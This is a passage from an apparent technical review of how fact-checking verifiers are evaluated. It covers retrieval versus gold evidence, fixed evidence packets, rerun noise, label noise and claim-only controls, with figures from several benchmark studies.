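Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | E)] + Var(E[Y | E])

Here E[…] means an average, and E alone is the packet. The first term is the variation that remains when the packet stays the same, averaged over the possible packets. It exists because a language model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. The second term, the retriever variance, measures how much the verifier's chance of being right changes from one packet to another. Using a fixed packet removes this term.

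In the two-verifier example, suppose a and b are each verifier's chances of being right on one claim. The second term is then r(1 − r)(a − b)². At r = 0.5, it is 0.09 for verifier A, out of a total variance of 0.24, and only 0.01 for verifier B, out of 0.21. B is less sensitive to search quality because it does nearly as well without the evidence, so low retriever variance is not a sign of careful reading.

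Fixing the packet doesn't always reduce the total variance either. A result that is correct with probability p has variance p(1 − p). With a complete packet, B's variance falls from 0.21 to 0.16. With an incomplete one, it rises to 0.24, even though the retriever no longer contributes any variance.

The variation that remains can be noticeable. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) sent a small Qwen model identical requests about 293 claims on two occasions, using temperature zero, a setting intended to make output repeatable. The model still gave a different verdict on 20 claims. Eleven of those changes affected whether the verdict was correct, but they nearly cancelled out, and accuracy moved by only one claim on each of three datasets. The researchers decided not to treat a difference of up to four percentage points as evidence, by itself, that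 one method was better.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the same law to separate the noise of repeated runs from the noise of which questions are in a test. He recommends comparing models question by question, because a ten-point gap between two students means more if they took the same exam. His example is HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems. If researchers treat two models' scores as independent, a gap must be about 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces this to about 8 points, and averaging over repeated runs as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

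Verifiers that judge the same claims can already be compared this way. Giving them the same evidence packets should make the comparison more precise, because differences in the passages they read could no longer cause them to disagree about a claim.

### A shared packet and a sufficient one

Fixed packets remove retriever variance whatever they contain, even five sentences about the bridge's architect, but the resulting score estimates a only if the packets are sufficient. People often confuse these two claims. Suppose a team freezes the results of a poor search and half of the packets are incomplete. Verifier B then beats verifier A by 0.70 to 0.60 on average, as it did with a live retriever at r = 0.5. Repeating the test with the same packets would tend to reproduce this result.

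Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues ran their search once, stored the top five sentences for each of 2,035 scientific claims, and gave the same stored sentences to four verifiers. They write that "differences in performance come from the models, not from retrieval". Qwen3 8B had the highest macro-F1 at 0.79, followed by Llama 3.1 8B at 0.72 and Mistral 7B at 0.64. DeBERTa, a smaller model trained for natural language inference, scored 0.32.

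The study removed retriever variance, since no verifier had better search results than another, but we don't know whether its scores estimate *a*. The search's 94% success rate comes from 166 separate development claims and counts a packet as a success if it holds at least one gold sentence. The researchers did not report how often the packets for the 2,035 test claims were sufficient. Most of those claims come from CliniFact, a dataset of clinical research claims that the retrieval check did not cover.

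This makes the errors hard to interpret. Qwen3 answered "not enough evidence" for 289 of the 858 supported claims. It was too cautious if the stored sentences did support those claims, but if they didn't, its verdict was right for the packet and was scored as an error. Mistral recognised more of the supported claims, 82% against Qwen3's 63%, but it also labelled 179 "not enough evidence" claims as "supported", compared with 35 for Qwen3. Insufficient packets would lower Qwen3's score for being cautious and raise Mistral's for accepting claims readily, so Qwen3's real lead may be larger than the scores suggest. Reading a sample of the stored packets would help settle this.

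Much of the gap between DeBERTa and the language models seems to come from the rule used to combine its judgments of separate sentences rather than from the judgments themselves. DeBERTa received the same five sentences as the other models but judged each one separately, and the researchers' program then combined the results. The rule compared support with contradiction and ignored the probability that a sentence was neutral, so it rarely produced "not enough evidence". It mislabeled 978 of the 1,025 claims for which that was the correct label. In 61.5% of those errors, DeBERTa had assigned more than 90% of its weighted probability to neutral. On the SciFact claims, none of which had that label, its accuracy was 74%, similar to the other models' 70–78%.

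Pavlíček and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion from a similar design. They gave ten verifiers identical packets and found that each answered NEI for some claims labelled supported or refuted. Because they had not checked whether the packets were sufficient, they do not count these verdicts as failures to use complete evidence.

Another way to make a packet sufficient is to supply everything. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims in peer reviews, includes a test that gives the verifier the entire manuscript. On one set of claims, GPT-5-mini scored 0.317 with the full manuscript and 0.297 with its best retriever. The researchers treat the first score as an upper bound on what better retrieval could achieve, and conclude that reasoning is what limits performance on these claims.

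Results from HERB suggest that this is not a safe upper bound. Choubey and colleagues gave models all the material about the relevant product, which included the evidence and much else. Llama-3.1-405B scored 18 with all of this material, 35 when it searched the same material, and 70 when it received only the linked evidence. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 77 with the full material and 86 with only the linked evidence. A manuscript is much shorter than a product's full records, so the effect in *Peerify* may be smaller. Still, a model's accuracy with complete evidence depends on how much other text surrounds that evidence, so a benchmark should report *a* together with the kind of packet that produced it.

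### Precision and validity

A test is precise if repeating it gives nearly the same score. It is valid if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) calls this construct validity and describes it as essential for tests of abstract abilities such as reasoning. Fixed packets mainly improve precision. They improve validity only by ruling out unequal search results as an explanation for a difference in scores, and the remaining explanations depend on premises 3 to 5.

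More data can't make up for a lack of validity. *Coverage, Not Averages* (Klearman, Revutchi et al., 2026) shows this for tests of retrievers. In one medical collection, 26 groups of related topics contained 17.3% of the documents but received 1.1% of the test queries. If a benchmark has no queries about a topic, adding queries about other topics makes the average more precise but doesn't correct the omission. Similarly, if word matching can settle most of the claims in a verification benchmark, adding 100,000 claims of the same kind will measure word matching very precisely.

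*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recommends two standard validity checks from the social sciences. Scores should agree with other tests of the same ability (convergent validity), and the pattern of agreement should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). Verifiers' scores with supplied evidence should therefore agree with their scores on other tests of inference from a text, and agree less closely with their scores on the same claims without evidence. The scores with and without evidence will probably still agree somewhat, because models that reason better often know more. But if the two sets of scores rank models almost identically, memory becomes a serious alternative to reasoning as an explanation for the scores with evidence.

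Validity also depends on which ability the researchers want to measure. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, gave six models the exact passage that settled each claim, and macro-F1 ranged only from 0.69 to 0.77. When the models had to find that passage among as many as ten candidate pages, scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.71. The first result measures how well models judge a passage, but it would mislead someone choosing a model that also has to decide which source to rely on.

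Choubey and colleagues checked more directly by reading the errors in HERB's oracle test. For each of two models, they examined 50 questions on which the model had scored zero despite receiving the linked evidence. They attributed 32 of Gemini-2.5-Flash's failures to flawed reasoning and 16 to overlooking part of the evidence; in the other 2, it gave no answer. For DeepSeek-R1, they attributed 24 failures to flawed reasoning and 11 to overlooked evidence. It gave no answer to the other 15, in some cases because it had used its whole output allowance on intermediate reasoning. Most of these failures fit a broad definition of reasoning, but running out of space is a different problem. The analysis did not include GPT-4o, so it doesn't explain why that model came first in the search test but last when given the evidence.

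## How much retrieval changes the score

A simple way to test the argument's first premise, that accuracy depends on the packet as well as the verifier, is to change the evidence while keeping the claims and the verifier the same. In tests from 2026, this changed the score by between less than 0.01 and 49 percentage points.

### Replacing retrieved evidence with gold evidence

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* covers the most varied material. The researchers ran nine systems, by their own count, on four datasets. Besides AVeriTeC and SciFact, they used ClimateFEVER, which pairs claims about climate change with sentences from Wikipedia, and ClimateCheck, which pairs social media posts with a collection of 394,269 scientific abstracts. The systems included random guessing, small classifiers that saw only the claim, two general language models (Llama 3.1 8B and 70B), and AIC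 CTU and SANCTUARY, the winner and runner-up of the 2025 AVeriTeC competition.

The researchers tested the two Llama models with no evidence, with retrieved evidence and with gold evidence. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Change | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, gold instead of retrieved | +16 | +19 | +14 | +20 |
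| Llama 70B, gold instead of retrieved | +14 | +18 | +15 | +22 |
| Llama 8B, retrieved instead of none | +21.6 | +0.3 | −24.4 | +3.9 |
| Llama 70B, retrieved instead of none | +6.8 | +0.3 | −19.4 | +20.1 |

Gold evidence helped both models on every dataset, so the premise holds. But the size of the gain depends as much on the retrievers as on the task. TF-IDF, a keyword method that gives rare words more weight, placed only 22% of the wanted evidence in its first five results on SciFact, 14% on ClimateFEVER, 13% on AVeriTeC and 8% on ClimateCheck. AIC CTU's own search found 73% on SciFact. A team starting with that retriever would presumably gain less from gold evidence.

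In the unusual case of ClimateCheck, retrieved evidence cut Llama 8B's accuracy from 53% to 28%, which is worse than random guessing (35%). Gold evidence added 14 points over retrieved evidence, which would bring the model to about 42%, still well below its accuracy with no evidence. The same calculation for Llama 70B gives about 50%, compared with 54% with no evidence. These estimates are rough because the researchers describe the retrieved passages as TF-IDF results in one comparison and as BM25 results in the other. If the estimates are about right, both models would be less accurate on this dataset with perfect retrieval than with no evidence. The models may be bad at matching slangy posts to formal abstracts, or the labels may be easier to guess from the posts than to derive from the evidence.

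The researchers conclude that better retrieval helps more than a better verifier. Their figures support this on three of the four datasets. With retrieved evidence, replacing Llama 8B with Llama 70B added only 1 to 6 points on SciFact, ClimateCheck and ClimateFEVER. On AVeriTeC it added 18 points (from 52.6% to 70.8%), slightly more than the smaller model gained from gold evidence. But macro-F1 on AVeriTeC rose by less than four points, because the larger model improved mainly on refuted claims, which are the most common.

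The ranking of systems also changed between datasets. SANCTUARY had the best macro-F1 on SciFact, at 0.70, but scored 0.31 on ClimateCheck, slightly below random guessing. The best system on ClimateCheck, at 0.61, was Longformer, a small model that the researchers had trained on the dataset's claims without any evidence. Within a single dataset, the ranking depended on the measure. On AVeriTeC, SANCTUARY gave more correct verdicts than AIC CTU (71% against 61%), but AIC CTU had the higher official AVeriTeC score (0.54 against 0.22), which also depends on the evidence a system found.

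### Whether retrieval is the bottleneck

The same study includes a smaller test with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. The model judged 63 AVeriTeC claims and 55 ClimateCheck claims with the same prompt in three conditions. In the retrieved condition, it read three TF-IDF-retrieved passages per claim.

| Evidence | AVeriTeC, correct of 63 | ClimateCheck, correct of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 (81.0%) | 38 (69.1%) |
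| Retrieved | 24 (38.1%) | 33 (60.0%) |
| Gold | 55 (87.3%) | 39 (70.9%) |

The retrieved packets caused the 49-point gap on AVeriTeC. The researchers argue that the gap cannot come from reasoning ability, since the model is the same in every row, and that retrieval is therefore the bottleneck even for a frontier model. But the gap doesn't show whether Claude read the packets badly, and there are reasons to think that many of its "wrong" verdicts were right for what it had been shown.

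The published prompt for the Llama models instructs the verifier to answer NEI when "evidence is insufficient to decide". If Claude had a similar instruction and received three irrelevant web passages about a claim, NEI was the correct verdict on those passages, but AVeriTeC would count it as an error unless the claim was one of the few labelled NEI. When Claude received no passages, it apparently answered from what it knew, and did well. The fall from 51 to 24 may therefore be largely due to Claude answering a different question, whether the passages settle the claim rather than whether the claim is true.

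Llama 70B's results suggest the same thing. It scored 71% on AVeriTeC with passages from a similarly weak keyword search, and the weaker model is unlikely to be so much better at reading them. More likely, Llama gave a definite verdict, usually "refuted", where Claude did not. The samples and the retrievers differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

One result counts against this reading. The researchers also built an agent that let Claude either give a verdict or ask for a second search. Claude asked for one on only 16 of the 63 AVeriTeC claims, but a model that found most packets insufficient would probably have asked far more often. The agent got 33 claims wrong, so at least 17 of its errors were on claims where it had not asked for more evidence. On those claims, it may have answered NEI or trusted bad passages. A count of Claude's verdicts by label would settle the matter, but the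 researchers report only accuracy and macro-F1.

Whether search is the bottleneck on AVeriTeC also depends on what the system may do. If it must base every verdict on retrieved text, search does limit it, and better search could add up to 31 correct verdicts. If it may use its own knowledge, discarding the retrieved packets would have recovered 27 of those 31 without better search. On ClimateCheck, search is not the bottleneck. Gold evidence corrected a net 6 of the 22 errors that Claude made with retrieved passages, leaving 16, so most of the errors there come from something other than search.

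In the AVeriTeC comparison, the gold and retrieved evidence also differ in form. The gold evidence is annotators' questions and answers joined together, which may already contain some of the reasoning, while the retrieved evidence is raw text from web pages.

### The same claims in small and large collections

Pavlíček and colleagues ran a more controlled test of the same premise, changing only the collection from which passages were retrieved. They used 293 claims: 100 from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0 (a later set written to be difficult for automated systems), and 100 from AVeriTeC. The same 9-billion-parameter Qwen model judged each claim from at most eight passages.

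In the easy condition, the collections held only passages cited in the datasets' annotations: 46 for FEVER, 52 for FEVER 2.0, and, for each AVeriTeC claim, its own handful of annotators' answers. Almost any search of collections this small will find the evidence. In the hard condition, the system searched either all of Wikipedia, split into 20.8 million passages, or the archived web pages that AVeriTeC supplies for each claim, which total 55 million passages. The table shows accuracy with a single search that combined keyword and embedding methods.

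| | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small collections | 81.0% | 74.2% | 65.0% |
| Full collections | 62.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% |
| Change in points (95% interval) | −19.0 (−30.3 to −9.8) | −17.2 (−29.7 to −4.4) | −29.0 (−41.0 to −17.0) |

For the Wikipedia claims, the loss came from those labelled NEI, which make up 65 of the 193 claims in the two FEVER sets. The verifier judged 49 of these correctly with the small collections and 14 with the full ones. The other 128 claims have gold evidence, and it judged 101 of them correctly with either size of collection. Failure to find the evidence among millions of other passages therefore explains almost none of the loss.

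The reason is that the researchers built the small collections from gold evidence, and NEI claims have none, so they contributed no passages. For 39 of the 65 claims, the small collection contained nothing on the subject, and the verifier answered NEI correctly on 38 of them. The other 26 were variants of claims that did have evidence, so the collection held related sentences, and the verifier was right on only 11. The full Wikipedia has related pages for nearly every claim. Suppose the claim is that the architect of the Velmar Bridge was left-handed. If the passages are about cricket and volcanoes, they clearly don't settle it. If they include the architect's biography, with a photograph caption about a pen in one hand, the verifier has to notice that a lot of relevant text still leaves the question open.

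Of the Qwen model's 51 errors on "not enough information" (NEI) claims in the full collection, 48 were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted", and the other three were technical failures. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the passages justified any of these verdicts. Some may be correct, since FEVER's NEI labels sometimes rest on a quick search. But most of the apparent drop in score from retrieval on these two datasets came from finding related text, and the small collections had made the verifier look much better at recognising insufficient evidence than it was.

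Accuracy on the other 128 claims held steady even though search got worse for them. The packet contained a complete set of gold sentences for 127 of these claims with the small collections and for 109 with the full ones. Some of the packets that lost gold sentences probably contained other passages with the same fact, or the model may have remembered the answer. Similarly, keyword search alone delivered complete evidence for 11 fewer FEVER claims than the combined method, yet its accuracy was four points higher.

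On AVeriTeC, the losses were instead on claims with definite labels. Correct verdicts on refuted claims dropped from 42 to 20 out of 66. Search was also far worse. Of the 99 claims for which annotators had cited a page, only 39 had all their cited pages in the archived collection, and only six had all of them in the packet.

Accuracy fell at least as much on claims with every cited page in the collection as on claims with a page missing, so missing pages alone don't explain the drop. Correct verdicts went from 26 to 13 on the 39 claims with every page present, and from 38 to 23 on the 60 claims with a page missing. Part of the drop probably occurred because the verifier failed to retrieve pages that were in the collection. The evidence also changed from annotators' answers to raw page text, as in the Claude experiment. The experiment cannot separate these causes, so the researchers treat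 only the Wikipedia comparison as a test of collection size.

More searching did not reverse the drop in score. In the full collections, an agent that chose its own searches made 8 to 11 model calls per claim, compared with about one for the single search. It scored 66.0% on FEVER, 51.6% on FEVER 2.0 and 42.0% on AVeriTeC, and none of these scores differed clearly from the single search's. Its packets contained complete gold evidence for fewer claims than the single search's did. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, it scored 1.5 points below the single search, with an interval for the difference from −5.2 to +2.1.

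The study's limits matter for its absolute scores. It uses one fairly small model for search control and judgement, and the researchers had already used all 293 claims while developing their system. They did not measure how this affected the results. On 714 further claims not used in development, the single search scored 63.4% and 52.4% in the full collection, close to the original figures.

### Errors with the evidence in hand

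On the small collections, the system also made errors after search had succeeded. Of its 62 errors on claims with gold evidence, 56 occurred when the packet contained all of that evidence. In two others, selection had dropped part of the evidence. The remaining four were technical failures, such as a reply that the program could not parse.

This is about as close as a working system gets to always having a complete packet, and the verifier was still far from perfect. On AVeriTeC it made 33 of those 56 errors, and its 65% accuracy was one point lower than always answering "refuted" would score. A packet counts as complete here if it held everything the annotators had marked. Nobody independently checked that this evidence settles each claim, so some of the 56 errors may be due to faults in the annotation.

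Of the 56 errors, 33 were NEI verdicts on claims labelled supported or refuted. The verifier returned NEI in 15 of these. In the other 18, it returned a definite verdict, but the system's rules changed it to NEI.

Pavlíček and colleagues had added these rules to stop the system from asserting anything it could not trace to a passage. One rule allows a "supported" verdict only if the model has rated at least one passage as clearly supporting the claim. Another sends claims about what somebody said to a second check of whether the passages establish who said it, what they said and when. The program recognises such claims by their reporting verbs, and it applied the check to "35% of revenue goes to states. (In Nigeria)" because it misclassified "states" as a verb. The check overturned ten verdicts, seven of which had been correct.

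On AVeriTeC, the rules together reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100. They made almost no difference on the two Wikipedia sets. Part of the overly cautious handling of real-world claims therefore came from the program around the model, which the final scores alone don't show.

Some rules also caught real inconsistencies. FEVER includes the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to their country's prosperity. The retriever found a sentence saying that the holiday honours those contributions, and the model correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but it entered "supported" in the verdict field. A rule detected that no passage supported the claim and changed the verdict to NEI, which was also wrong. The same thing happened with four other claims. It is hard to call these errors failures to reason from the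 evidence, although an accuracy score counts them that way.

### What still varies with a fixed packet

Even with a shared packet, as in the argument's second premise, the score can move for reasons that have little to do with inference.

Simply repeating a run can change the scores. The 20 changed verdicts among 293 identical requests, mentioned above, came from the small collections. With the full collections, a second run changed 32 verdicts, although all but one of the requests were identical. The total number of correct verdicts only rose from 151 to 152, but scores on individual datasets changed more. FEVER rose from 62% to 66%, AVeriTeC rose from 36% to 38%, and FEVER 2.0 fell from 57% to 52%. A researcher who had changed the prompt between the two runs could easily have credited the new prompt with the four-point gain on FEVER.

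This noise seems to depend on how the computer serves the model. Pavlíček and colleagues found signs that their server was reusing stored intermediate results from earlier requests. They suspect that this affected the replies, but did not test it. In a later run they kept one copy of the model loaded throughout, and its replies matched those of the first run on 292 of 293 claims. On the 714 further claims, two consecutive runs agreed completely. But the same setup had also produced the 32 changes, so one pair of matching runs is weak evidence that a setup is stable.

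The order of passages may matter too. On AVeriTeC's small collections, the researchers compared embedding search with and without a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the results. For 99 of 100 claims, both versions gave the verifier the same passages, though in a different order for 31 of them. Accuracy was 65% with the reranker and 61% without it. Identical runs also vary, so the order may explain all of that difference or very little of it. Benchmarks that supply a packet can avoid this problem by fixing the order too, but the score then applies only to that order.

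Verifiers also differ in their decision threshold, or how much support they require before accepting a claim. The ten verifiers that received identical packets came from eight model families. On the 215 claims labelled supported or refuted, the number of NEI verdicts ranged from 17 for the 9B Qwen model to 82 for a 30B Nemotron model. Larger models did not reliably give fewer NEI verdicts, as Qwen's 27B version gave 37 and its 122B version gave 28. Some of these verdicts may have been correct given the evidence in the packet.

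How much a model's caution lowers its score depends on the mix of labels. A 30B model called Muse Glimmer gave 75 of these NEI verdicts. On FEVER, where a third of the claims are labelled NEI, it scored 81%, one point above the 9B Qwen model. On AVeriTeC, where only 7 of the 100 claims are labelled NEI, it scored 54% to Qwen's 72%. Both models read the same packets, so search did not cause the difference. The scores are also not enough to conclude that Muse Glimmer reasons as well as Qwen about encyclopedia facts but much worse about politics. Part of its deficit came from the validation rules, which lowered its count of correct verdicts by 15 across the three datasets and raised the 9B Qwen model's by four.

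Across all ten models, scores ranged from 72% to 85% on FEVER, from 60% to 80% on FEVER 2.0 and from 48% to 72% on AVeriTeC. Changing the verifier can therefore affect a score about as much as switching from a tiny collection to all of Wikipedia did. No model came first on all three datasets.

Errors in the answer key also make the scores less certain. For *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, two Claude models independently reviewed 40 verdicts scored as wrong. Both judged the label mistaken or debatable in 38% of cases. The two reviewers agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers treated differences below about five points as possible label noise.

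That threshold is a rule of thumb. Forty errors from four datasets are too few to estimate how noisy any one dataset is, and two models from the same company may make the same mistakes. Still, the threshold is close to the four points that Pavlíček and colleagues set aside for a different reason. Averaging over many runs reduces rerun noise, but it doesn't correct wrong labels, and neither does a shared packet.

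### When changing the retriever makes little difference

In *Peerify*, retrieval matters in one case and seems not to matter in several others. The main benchmark has 800 claims that reviewers made about papers submitted to two machine learning conferences, and a verifier has to check each claim against the manuscript. A separate set has 500 claims taken from the manuscripts, so all of them are supported. The researchers tested five verifiers with four retrievers: keyword search and embedding search, each with and without reranking.

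On the 500 manuscript claims, the verifier o4-mini scored between 82% and 90% depending on the retriever, and 98.8% when it received the exact paragraph each claim came from (the gold paragraph). The researchers attribute the 8.4-point gap between its best score with a retriever and its score with the gold paragraph entirely to retrieval. The gap was 10.6 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. Qwen2.5-7B scored higher with ten retrieved passages (86.0%) than with the gold paragraph alone (81.6%).

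Retrieval probably did not account for the whole difference in score, even for o4-mini. The researchers read 150 errors the five verifiers made with retrieved passages. The right passage was missing in 54 of them. In another 83, it was present, but the verifier called the claim only partly supported because some detail, such as an exact count, did not appear word for word. The gold condition replaces ten passages with one paragraph, so besides guaranteeing the evidence, it removes distracting text, which may prevent some over-strict verdicts. Qwen2.5-7B's result suggests that the surrounding text can also help.

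Changing the retriever made very little difference on the reviewers' claims. For one set of labels, o4-mini's accuracy stayed between 23.4% and 24.4% with all four retrievers. This fits the researchers' conclusion that reasoning limits accuracy, but the labels are a further reason to doubt that conclusion.

Each of the 800 claims has two labels, one based on the manuscript and the other on whether the authors accepted the claim in their replies to the reviewers. The two labels agree for only 175 claims (22%). A verifier that reproduced every manuscript-based label would therefore score 22% against the reply-based labels, slightly below the 23% to 32% that the actual verifiers scored. An author may concede a point that the manuscript does not settle, and no retrieval or reasoning method that works from the manuscript could be expected to predict that.

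People also labeled 300 of the claims, and GPT-5-mini barely improved on this set when given the full manuscript. The set's mix of labels looks much more like that of the reply-based set than the manuscript-based one, so it may have the same problem. Always answering "partially supported" would score 36% on it, higher than any verifier scored with any of the four retrievers. When verifiers do no better than a constant answer, the score may stay the same under a new retriever only because the test can't detect an improvement, so an unchanged score doesn't show that search is good enough.

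*NLPCC 2026 Task 10* (2026) gives a cleaner example of better retrieval barely affecting the score. It describes a system that judges whether cited paragraphs support a statement, using DeBERTa, the small language model discussed earlier as a verifier of scientific claims. Keyword search included a gold paragraph among the candidates in 98% to 99% of cases. The verifier was evidently good, and better search could hardly have improved its results, since supplying the gold paragraphs directly only raised macro-F1 from 91.902 to 91.907.

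### When the retriever finds the wrong kind of source

The biomedical study *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* is at the other extreme. It tested verifiers on 1,752 health claims from five datasets. The researchers searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, once per claim and stored the results, so all the models read the same abstracts. The table gives average macro-F1 for language models that returned only a verdict and for smaller classifiers trained on biomedical text.

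| Evidence | Language models | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.331 | 0.547 |
| Retrieved from PubMed | 0.343 | 0.386 |
| Gold | 0.648 | 0.692 |

Gold evidence nearly doubled the language models' score, while retrieved abstracts barely raised it. The classifiers scored much lower with retrieved abstracts than with no evidence. Both kinds of verifier could evidently use good evidence, but the search seldom found it. When a claim's original source was a known PubMed article, the search returned that article in its first ten results only 22% of the time.

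The averages hide large differences between the five datasets. On PubMedQA, whose claims come from research abstracts, the search found the source article for 90% of the claims, and retrieval raised the language models' macro-F1 from 0.12 to 0.50. On PUBHEALTH, which covers news and public health rumours and supplies more than half of the test claims, retrieval lowered macro-F1 from 0.26 to 0.22. An abstract about a disease does not establish whether a particular minister said something about it, so even a perfect retriever might find nothing useful in the collection for such a claim.

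Retrieval raised the language models' score on SciFact's claims from 0.29 to 0.49, even though the search never returned the listed source article in its first ten results. Other abstracts presumably reported similar findings. On HealthFC, a set of health claims, retrieval raised the language models' score from 0.34 to 0.47, but the same passages tended to make the classifiers less confident of the right label.

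The researchers also simulated a simple remedy, using retrieved evidence only for the datasets where it had helped the classifiers. This raised the classifiers' average to 0.567, compared with 0.547 with no retrieval and 0.386 with retrieval on every dataset. Because they chose the datasets by looking at the test results, a real system would probably gain less. The gold scores may also be inflated, because in 588 test cases the evidence text appears in another part of the dataset, and a classifier trained on that text could have an unfair advantage. The study used only one search pipeline, so its results are little guide to how a better one would perform.

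### Conditions under which retrieval dominates

By the earlier formula, replacing real search with perfect search raises accuracy by (1 − r)(a − b). The gain is large only if search often fails and the verifier is much more accurate with the evidence than without it. The table shows these studies' results alongside how well search worked in each. The studies measure search differently, so the order is only approximate.

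| Test | Gold evidence found by search | Gain from gold evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, ClimateCheck | 8% in five results | 11 points of accuracy |
| Claude Opus 4.8, AVeriTeC | 13% in five results | 49 points of accuracy |
| Llama 70B, SciFact | 22% in five results | 18 points of accuracy |
| Language models, biomedical claims | 22% in ten results | 31 points of macro-F1 |
| o4-mini, *Peerify* manuscript claims | 53% in ten results | 8 points of accuracy |
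| Qwen 9B, Wikipedia claims with gold evidence | Complete for 85% of claims | None |
| DeBERTa, *NLPCC 2026 Task 10* | 98–99% of cases | Under 0.01 points of macro-F1 |

The gains are large where search finds less than a quarter of the evidence and small where it finds most of it. Within the upper rows, however, search quality does not predict the gain. Claude had the worst search results on ClimateCheck but gained the least of the four, because it did nearly as well with no evidence as with the gold evidence. It gained the most on AVeriTeC because its accuracy with poor packets was so low. That may be because it answered NEI when a packet lacked enough evidence. A verifier that guessed more often in those cases would have shown a smaller retrieval effect from the same search results.

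The o4-mini row has a similar explanation. Its best retriever missed the right section almost half the time, yet the verifier was correct on 90% of the claims. By the formula, it must have been right on about 81% of the claims whose section was missing. All of these claims are supported, so a verifier that tends to answer "supported" makes few extra errors when search fails. A manuscript may also repeat the same fact in other sections.

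The formula doesn't cover claims labelled NEI, because they have no gold evidence to retrieve. But these claims accounted for the whole net loss on Wikipedia in the experiment by Pavlíček and colleagues. A benchmark with many NEI claims can therefore show a large difference between scores with supplied and retrieved evidence, even when the retriever finds all the gold evidence. A better retriever would then return text even more closely related to the claims, and the verifier might do worse.

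Whether retrieval is the main limit on the score also depends on what the score measures. In *NLPCC 2026 Task 10*, gold paragraphs made no practical difference to the verdicts, but the task also has a joint score that requires both the verdict and the evidence to be right, on which the system scored 82%. Correcting every verdict while keeping the system's chosen evidence would have raised this to 88%. The remaining 12 points were lost because the system ranked gold paragraphs too low.

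## Reading the evidence or recalling the answer

A model without a retriever still has what it learned in training, so the argument's fourth premise, that the verdict comes from the packet and not from memory, needs its own test. If the claim is "Tim Roth is an English actor" and the packet is the opening of his Wikipedia article, a model that has memorized the article doesn't need the packet. A model that has learned nothing about him may still do well on claims such as "Tim Roth failed to become an actor", if it has learned that claims containing "failed to" are usually false. A third model may give the dataset's most common label.

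Remembered facts are useful to a fact-checker, but clues in a claim's wording usually work only on the dataset that contains them. A verifier that relies on either is not reasoning from the evidence. The usual test for this is the claim-only condition, which gives the verifier the claim without any evidence.

### The claim-only control

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained the early language model BERT to label FEVER's claims without any evidence. It labeled 61.7% of them correctly, compared with 33.3% for giving every claim the same label. NSMN, then the leading system that read evidence, scored only about eight percentage points higher than BERT.

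The main cause seems to have been wording, because FEVER's annotators often made a claim false by negating it. Refuted claims contained 88% of the occurrences of "failed to" in the training data and 96% in the development data. To estimate how much outside knowledge contributed, Schuster and colleagues trained two versions of a simpler claim-only model. The version that started from word representations learned from a large body of text scored 57.3%, and the version that started from random ones, which contain no outside knowledge, scored 54.1%. Most of that model's advantage over always giving the same answer therefore came from the claims themselves. Current language models contain far more outside knowledge, so this result may not hold for them.

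A model can more easily score well without evidence when there are only two labels. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), the BERT-like model RoBERTa scored 61.5% on FEVER from the claim alone and 88.9% with evidence. Without the "not enough info" (NEI) claims, the scores were 79.1% and 92.2%. A model that scores 79% on supported and refuted claims may therefore not be using the evidence.

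*HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) presents a dataset together with the no-evidence control. Its claims combine facts from two to four Wikipedia articles, and each is labeled "supported" or "not supported". The 4,000 development claims are split evenly between the two labels. BERT judged 63.7% of them correctly without evidence and 81.2% with gold evidence.

| Articles needed | Claim only | With gold evidence | Difference in points |
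|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.5% | 79.8% | 22.3 |
| 3 | 67.7% | 83.5% | 15.8 |
| 4 | 63.6% | 78.6% | 15.0 |

The claims that should require combining the most evidence gained the least from having it. These claims are also longer, which leaves more room for clues, though the researchers did not test that explanation. The researchers had tried to limit clues. For example, they chose negated claims so that 60% contained no explicit negation word, and they used BERT to suggest some word substitutions because human annotators kept choosing from the same small vocabulary.

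During the annotation of FEVEROUS, Aly and colleagues checked whether particular words tended to go with particular verdicts and found no strong association. They also required annotators to record the most relevant evidence for NEI claims, so that the presence of evidence would not reveal the label. A claim-only BERT scored 58% on the finished dataset, compared with 56% for always giving the most common label. This was a large improvement on FEVER, but a model can still remember relevant facts when the wording gives no clues. Larger models have since done better than chance on FEVEROUS without seeing any evidence.

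### Evidence gain

Evidence gain is a verifier's accuracy with evidence minus its claim-only accuracy. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, measured both for five open models. The models had to label each claim "supported" or "refuted", with 4,000 claims each from HoVer and FEVEROUS and 907 from ClimateFEVER. In the evidence condition, the only passages in the prompt were the claim's gold sentences. The table gives accuracy without and with evidence, followed by the gain in points.

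| Model | HoVer | FEVEROUS | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% → 61% (+6) | 62% → 76% (+14) | 72% → 80% (+8) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% → 63% (+10) | 62% → 82% (+20) | 75% → 79% (+4) |
| Qwen3 8B | 61% → 63% (+2) | 61% → 81% (+20) | 79% → 83% (+4) |
| Qwen3 32B | 64% → 65% (+1) | 64% → 82% (+18) | 82% → 85% (+3) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% → 63% (+5) | 62% → 82% (+20) | 83% → 84% (+1) |

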